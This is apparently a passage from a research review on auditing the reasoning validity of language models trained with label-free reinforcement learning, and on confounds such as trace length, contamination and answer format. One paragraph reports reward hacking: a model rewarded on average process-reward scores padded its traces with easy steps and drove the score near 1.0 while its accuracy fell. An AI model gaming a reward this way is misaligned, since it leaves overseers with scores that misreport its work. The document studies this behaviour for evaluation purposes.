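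Flawed reasoning also reaches the right answer more often on multiple-choice questions than on free-answer ones, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. This narrows the gap between valid and invalid traces that Wen and colleagues' theorem relies on. An audit on multiple-choice questions is therefore likely to find more traces with right answers but flawed reasoning, whichever reward the training used.

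### The loss of transitional words

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, looked for signs of reasoning in the words the models produced. They trained several Qwen models on 7,500 MATH problems using three rewards based on model confidence. In most of the base models, accuracy rose for about 20 training steps and then declined. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little.

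To explain this, they counted transitional words. Some of these, such as "but" and "wait", often introduce a change of direction, while others, such as "since" and "because", introduce a reason. The frequencies during training with self-certainty were:

| Model | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
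| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

A model tends to be uncertain when it writes words that question its earlier reasoning, so a reward for confidence makes those words rarer. Zhang and colleagues argue that this helps at first, because the model finishes its answer instead of second-guessing itself. Later, they say, it becomes overconfident and settles on its first idea even when it's wrong.

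The word counts do not establish this account. Their frequency fell fastest in the first 20 steps, when accuracy was generally rising, and in Qwen3-4B it hardly changed afterwards. Under this account, losing these words could help or harm, so their frequency alone cannot show which is happening. He and colleagues also object that base models in their experiments started with higher entropy than versions with further training but collapsed sooner, the opposite of what one would expect if high entropy protected reasoning.

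The count is even harder to interpret as a proxy for validity. A model that writes "wait" less often may be making fewer mistakes or correcting fewer of them, and one that writes "because" less often may be leaving out reasons or just using a different phrase. The effect on an audit also depends on the labelling rule. If the rule counts errors in exploratory branches, as Yeadon and colleagues' does, a model that stopped exploring could avoid those errors without understanding the problems any better.

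Zhang and colleagues also counted right answers separately from correctly formatted ones. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, the results were:

| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The total of 261 right answers at step 40 is corrected from the 235 that Zhang and colleagues report. The counts in their table add up to 261 right and 235 wrong answers, so they appear to have swapped the two totals. The number of right answers therefore fell by 30 between steps 0 and 40, not by 56. They take the fall as evidence that the model's reasoning deteriorated. The smaller decline still points in that direction, but it measures the model's answers rather than its reasoning.

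Response length is no better as a proxy. Roy and colleagues found that traces from the 7-billion-parameter model grew longer during training, while those from the smallest model did not. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters wrote traces of similar length, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model was much more accurate. Roy and colleagues conclude that length does not directly reflect the strength of a model's reasoning.

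### Rewards that look inside the trace

Some label-free methods use more of the trace than its last line. CoVo, the method that *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proposes, stops a trace before each step and asks how probable the model finds each of the final answers that appeared among its samples. The distance from the partial trace $s_i$ to an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens is

$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j})$$

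where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the next token. A small distance means that the model already finds the answer likely. Consistency is the share of these stopping points at which the trace's own final answer is the closest. Volatility records how late in the trace another answer was still closer.

In samples from MATH and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, traces with right answers usually moved towards their own final answer early and stayed there, while traces with wrong answers fluctuated more. This is a correlation with right answers, not with valid steps, as the butterfly problem shows. Suppose the first step of a three-step trace gives one-third of nine as 4. The model's most likely answer is 6 before that step and 5 after it. There is a stopping point before each step, and the last two agree with the final answer of 5. The trace therefore scores well, with 67% consistency and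 0 volatility, even though its first step is wrong.

CoVo then groups the traces by final answer. All $G$ traces in a group receive the same main reward:

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathrm{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\big)\right\rVert$$

Here $\mathrm{Con}_i$ and $\mathrm{Vol}_i$ are the consistency and volatility of trace $i$. Because the formula treats volatility as an angle between 0 and 1 radian, the reward is always between 88% and 100% of the group's average consistency. Volatility therefore has little influence, and it has none if all the traces in a group are equally volatile.

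The grouping matters more for validity because a valid trace and a flawed one receive the same main reward if they reach the same answer, as under a majority vote. Only a smaller bonus for exploring less probable steps can make their rewards differ, and it does not depend on whether a step is true. CoVo can change which answers training favours, but its main reward cannot make the model prefer a valid derivation of an answer to a flawed one.

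High consistency can also mean that the trace made no difference. If the model's answer is fixed before the first step, consistency is 100%, but causal importance, the measure Yu and colleagues used, is close to zero. A rise in consistency during training could therefore come from better derivations or from traces that don't affect the answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* reports that CoVo raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH from 65.4% (with worked examples in the prompt) to 68.2%, but accuracy doesn't show which explanation is correct.

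Lu and colleagues' method, selective internal feedback, sorts a response's tokens from most to least certain and compares responses to the same question at ten points along this ranking. One response beats another if it is more certain at eight or more points. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. The method excludes responses that are too short.

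They designed it this way because rewarding different tokens had different effects. When they rewarded only the tenth of tokens the model was most certain about, accuracy rose quickly and then dropped sharply. The model kept more of its early gain when they rewarded only the tenth it was least certain about, possibly because the tokens it is most certain about are routine text, which it can produce more of without solving anything.

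The new method was more stable than INTUITOR. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 24.0% accuracy over 12 benchmarks before training, 34.5% at INTUITOR's best checkpoint and 39.2% at the new method's final checkpoint. Training with known answers reached 36.1%. Late in training, 73.3% of the responses the new method kept to learn from had right answers, compared with 71.1% of all responses.

These figures again measure answers. Sorting the tokens also discards their order, so the reward does not reflect whether the model was uncertain at one crucial step or in many unimportant places. The method may keep a model from collapsing, but its success does not show that the traces became more valid.

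### Step scores as a training reward

Fan and colleagues' method, PROSE, rewards the reasoning steps. It uses Med-PRM, a process reward model for medicine, to estimate the probability that each step is correct. The reward for a trace is its lowest step score, or zero if it has no readable answer. The training needs no answer key, but its reward comes from a separate model, so it is not label-free in the sense of a model learning only from its own outputs.

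On four medical multiple-choice benchmarks, PROSE raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 74.0%, while TTRL reached 67.1%. After training on one benchmark, the model also improved on the three others by about 1 to 9 percentage points. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned reasoning that transfers to new questions. This improvement was largest on the benchmark most similar to the training questions, and it was measured only in accuracy, so the reasoning steps remain unexamined.

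The step scores from training cannot fill this gap, because the model was learning to raise them. When Fan and colleagues rewarded the average step score instead of the lowest, the average rose to nearly 1.0, while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's. The model could raise the average by adding easy steps around a bad one, so an auditor who trusted Med-PRM's scores would have concluded that almost every step was correct. Rewarding the lowest score removed this way of raising the reward, which levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75, and accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

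Med-PRM's step scores would be more credible for the model trained with TTRL, because Med-PRM played no part in that model's reward. Fan and colleagues report no such scores for that model's traces. These scores from before and after training, with human labels for a sample from each checkpoint, would provide the direct comparison missing for majority-vote training.

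## Changes in length, format and solved problems that imitate a change in validity

An audit that labels every step correctly can still mislead, because the share of flawed traces depends on how many steps the model writes, which problems it solves and whether the scoring program can parse its answers, as well as on how reliable each step is. Training can change all of these, with or without labels.

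### Longer traces and the chance of an error

Suppose each step has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The share of $n$-step traces with at least one false step is then $1 - 0.98^{n}$, which is 18% for 10 steps and 45% for 30. A model that learned to write three times as many steps would therefore look much less sound, even though its steps were equally good. If training also halved the error rate per step, 26% of the 30-step traces would still contain a false step, compared with 18% of the 10-step traces before training.

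Label-free training can make reasoning traces longer or shorter. Roy and colleagues saw a 7-billion-parameter model's traces grow, while one of the rewards that He and colleagues tested drove a model towards very short outputs. Shortening traces from 30 steps to 10 would cut the share of flawed traces from 45% to 18% without making any step more reliable.

The effect is steeper if errors become more likely as a trace goes on. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose this for puzzles that require exact tracking of a changing state, such as the order of a shuffled list. Their values for GPT-4o imply an error rate of 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. At those rates, 23% of 10-step traces and 66% of 30-step traces would contain an error. They fitted the rates to the fall in accuracy on deeper puzzles, not to labelled steps, and do not extend the claim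 to short arithmetic problems.

### Adjusting for length

Several measures try to remove the effect of length. With a constant 2% error rate, they give these results:

| Measure | 10-step traces | 30-step traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one error | 18% | 45% |
| Errors per step | 2% | 2% |
| Average position of the first error, in flawed traces | Step 5.3 | Step 14.0 |
| First-error rate at each step | 2% | 2% |

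Errors per step gives the right result here, but it depends on how the trace is divided into steps. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, had people and a language model divide the same traces into units. In almost all of the mismatches, one side split a sentence that the other left whole, and the model made the finer split nearly twice as often. Using the same software for both checkpoints does not fully solve this, because training may turn long sentences into numbered lists, which raises the number of steps without changing the argument.

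Padding also lowers the error rate. A 10-step trace with one error has an error rate of 10%, and adding ten steps that restate the question or state a plan would halve it. Lee and colleagues label plans, restatements and comments separately from inferences, so an auditor could divide the number of errors by the number of inferences alone. That would exclude most padding, but not correct calculations that serve no purpose. Propagated errors raise the rate, because one early mistake can make ten later steps wrong.

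The average position of the first error is misleading by itself. In the table it moves from step 5.3 to step 14.0 only because longer traces have room for later errors, but this looks like an improvement. To avoid this problem, the auditor can compute a first-error rate for each step number by dividing the number of traces whose first false step falls there by the number that reached that step without an earlier error. This requires knowing exactly where the first error is, and annotators in the physics pilot agreed on the location only 43% of the time. Grouping steps into blocks of five would reduce the effect of these disagreements. Late steps also come mostly from hard problems, so the rate can rise along the trace because the problems are harder.

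Another remedy, comparing only traces of equal length, can mislead because training changes which problems produce traces of that length. Suppose the error rate per step is 1% on easy problems and 3% on hard ones, both before and after training. Training triples the length of every trace, from 10 steps to 30 on easy problems and from 30 to 90 on hard ones. An auditor who compares 30-step traces is then comparing hard problems before training with easy problems after it. The share of traces with at least one error falls from 60% to 26%, although the error rate per step has not changed on either kind of problem.

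*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) contains an example of this distortion. Overall, errors late in a trace spread less often than errors in the middle (22.5% against 27.4%). Among traces with three or four steps remaining, the order reversed (30.6% for late errors against 23.1% for middle ones). A nearly finished trace with so few steps left must be short, and short traces in that data came disproportionately from harder tasks.

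Comparing traces on the same question removes differences in difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) does this with a regression that includes a separate baseline for each problem and a term for length. It compares right and wrong traces, but an auditor could use the same design to compare traces from before and after training and estimate the difference in validity at equal length. If training made traces sounder by removing unnecessary steps, the regression would attribute that improvement to length and leave it out of the estimate.

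The unadjusted share is still worth reporting, because a reader who relies on every step in a 30-step trace has a 45% risk of encountering at least one false statement. An audit should also report the distribution of trace lengths and the first-error rate, separately for easy and hard questions.

### Errors that the model abandons

Long traces often contain attempts that the model drops. To find out how many errors affect the answer, Lee and colleagues turned 1,260 traces into graphs that link each unit of text to the earlier units it depends on. The traces came from five finished models, so the results do not measure the effect of label-free training. The models answered competition mathematics problems, science questions and debate topics. Gemini models drew the graphs and judged whether each inference was correct, using a scheme that the researchers had developed by annotating 31 traces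 by hand.

For the three reasoning models, on mathematics and science, a reported 79.6% of errors had no link to any final answer, 6.0% fed into a right answer and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. These averages weight six combinations of model and benchmark equally, although one had 61 errors and another had 3,398. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 83%, 6% and 11%.

Their results also show how much the counting rule can matter when comparing models. They treat QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as the counterpart of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each model wrote one trace for each of the 30 AIME problems and each of 198 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA benchmark.

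| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, all errors | 83 | 123 |
| AIME, errors that feed into an answer | 55 | 25 |
| GPQA, all errors | 438 | 3,398 |
| GPQA, errors that feed into an answer | 267 | 585 |

On AIME, QwQ looks worse if every error counts, but better if only errors the answer depends on count. On GPQA, it looks worse either way. The two models may differ in more than one stage of training, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison. The table also counts errors rather than flawed traces, so it doesn't give a conditional validity rate.

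The finding that most errors go unused is fairly secure. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 of these errors and attributed only three to a missing link. In 12 cases the model had switched to another strategy, and in 10 it had corrected the mistake. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as annotator for one model's AIME traces, the unused share changed only from 89.3% to 89.7%.

The split among the remaining errors is much less certain. In the same test, the share contributing to right answers rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, while the share contributing to wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The errors behind right answers matter most for the conditional validity rate. The judge also made mistakes. People confirmed 94 of the 153 errors it flagged, considered 29 partly wrong and rejected 30.

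Whether abandoned errors should count depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone checking whether the final argument supports the answer can ignore them. Counting them could penalise sound reasoning, since a proof by contradiction deliberately starts from a false assumption. But someone who reads the trace to learn what the model believes may be misled by a false claim that the model drops without comment. Corrections can also be wrong. When a model explicitly corrected itself, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to only 84%.

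Whether to count abandoned errors could matter for confidence rewards, because a model that explores less also abandons fewer errors. Annotators should record whether the answer depends on each error, so the audit can report the flaw rate with and without abandoned errors.

### Newly solved problems

In the invented 200-trace example, the conditional validity rate fell from 75% to 70%. Splitting the correct-answer traces by whether the starting model had already solved the problem could explain the whole fall:

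| Correct-answer traces | Number | Valid | Conditional validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| After training, previously solved problems | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| After training, newly solved problems | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| After training, all | 120 | 84 | 70% |

Nothing got worse. The model kept its 60 valid solutions and added 24 more, but the new problems brought the average down. If the model still solves all the old problems, the change in the rate is

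$$v_1 - v_0 = (v_{\text{old}} - v_0) + w\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

where $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the overall rates before and after training, $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ are the rates after training on previously and newly solved problems, and $w$ is the newly solved share of correct-answer traces. Here the first term is 0 and the second is one-third of −15 points, or −5.

Newly solved problems are likely to be harder, and right answers to hard problems more often rest on flawed reasoning, so solving more of them can lower the share of correct answers with valid reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) examined a 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems from the MATH collection. Among solutions with correct answers, it found flaws in fewer than 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest. It also estimated a rate of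 30% for problems on which the majority vote was wrong and only one of 256 samples was right, the kind a model might newly solve after training. The samples were small, with 20 problems per level, but Wang and colleagues found the same trend across benchmarks. When a model stops solving hard problems, the share with valid reasoning rises.

An audit should report the two groups separately, alongside the joint rate, which rose from 30% to 42% in the example. Separating them reliably requires many samples from the starting model. If that model solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 43% chance of giving no right answer in eight attempts, so the auditor would often count the problem as newly solved. With 64 attempts, the chance is about 0.1%. The auditor should also give the previously solved problems fixed weights, because a problem with two correct traces before training and eight afterwards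 would otherwise count four times as much after training.

### Answer format and task familiarity

A change in format can look like a gain in the joint rate. Suppose the starting model in the example had 24 more valid traces with right answers, but wrote those answers in a form the scoring program could not read. Its true joint rate would then be 42%, and the whole apparent gain would come from learning to put the answer in the expected place.

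Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, argue that many published gains in reasoning are artifacts of task familiarity. Before comparing scores, they briefly trained every model, first with reinforcement learning on one labelled example to teach the format, then with a majority-vote reward on the benchmark's own questions. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with further training had outscored the original by an average of 27.07 percentage points, but the gap almost disappeared once all the models had received this brief training.

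After a short course of training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, and the lead of its further-trained version fell from 49.4 points to 5.75. Part of that change may come from differences in evaluation, since the scores from before the short course were taken from earlier papers.

To test whether the models had simply fitted the benchmark, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 and evaluated on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept their advantage, an exception to the main pattern.

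The equal scores show that a base model can reach the same accuracy with almost no labels. Wang and Heckel measured only answers, so their results do not establish whether the short course, which included 300 steps of majority-vote training, also changed how the model reasons. Labelling traces from before the course, after the single example and after the majority-vote training would show where any change in validity occurred.

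Even rewards that carry no information can raise accuracy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on meaningless strings of tokens and rewarded it at random. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The best run is not typical. In a related experiment, the best of 16 runs gained 43.5 points, but the average gain was 13.7.

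This suggests adding a control run with random rewards to the audit. If validity rises as much in that run as under a majority-vote reward, the votes probably did not cause the improvement. Because results vary so much between runs, the auditor would need several runs with each reward.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that wrapping questions in the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from adapting to the template, and accuracy ended near the level the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B had reached without the template. An auditor should therefore test both checkpoints with and without the template, and have someone read a sample of the answers the program rejected.

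### Recalled answers

Benchmark contamination means that a model was trained on the test problems before the experiment, usually because they were in the web text used for its initial training. Wu and colleagues tested for it by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, Qwen completed none. It completed 20% of the problems from AIME 2024, the benchmark on which TTRL reported its best-known gain for this model, but none from AIME 2025.

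Contamination could lower the conditional validity rate, because a model that has memorized an answer can give it even when its steps are weak. Mang and colleagues had their model, which was trained on known answers, respond without reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most probable responses for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

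It could also raise the rate, because a model can memorize a whole solution. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the first 40% of a problem, reproduced the rest and wrote a complete, correct derivation. An annotator would mark every step valid, but the trace would be poor evidence of how the model reasons about a new problem.

Wu and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching wrong majority answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably, while a Llama model gained little or got worse. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards. They conclude that misleading rewards help the Qwen model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same memorisation pattern in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo models.

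Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues' OLMo checkpoints also improved with random rewards on newly generated problems. It is still a serious concern for the many label-free studies that test Qwen models on MATH-500 or AIME 2024. An audit should include problems written after the model's initial training. On older benchmarks, auditors can report validity separately for problems that the starting model answers correctly without reasoning.

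### How to detect each confound

| Confound | Direction of the bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Longer traces | Steps look less reliable; shorter traces have the opposite effect | First-error rate at each step, by difficulty |
| Padding | Errors per step fall | Divide by inferences only |
| More abandoned attempts | Flaw rate rises if abandoned errors count | Report the rate with and without them |
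| Newly solved problems | Conditional validity rate usually falls | Separate newly and previously solved problems; report the joint rate |
| Answer format | Joint rate rises | Read rejected answers; test several prompts |
| Task familiarity | Accuracy and joint rate usually rise | Control runs with random rewards |
| Contamination | Conditional validity rate falls if the model recalls answers, rises if it recalls solutions | New problems; partial prompts; answers without reasoning |
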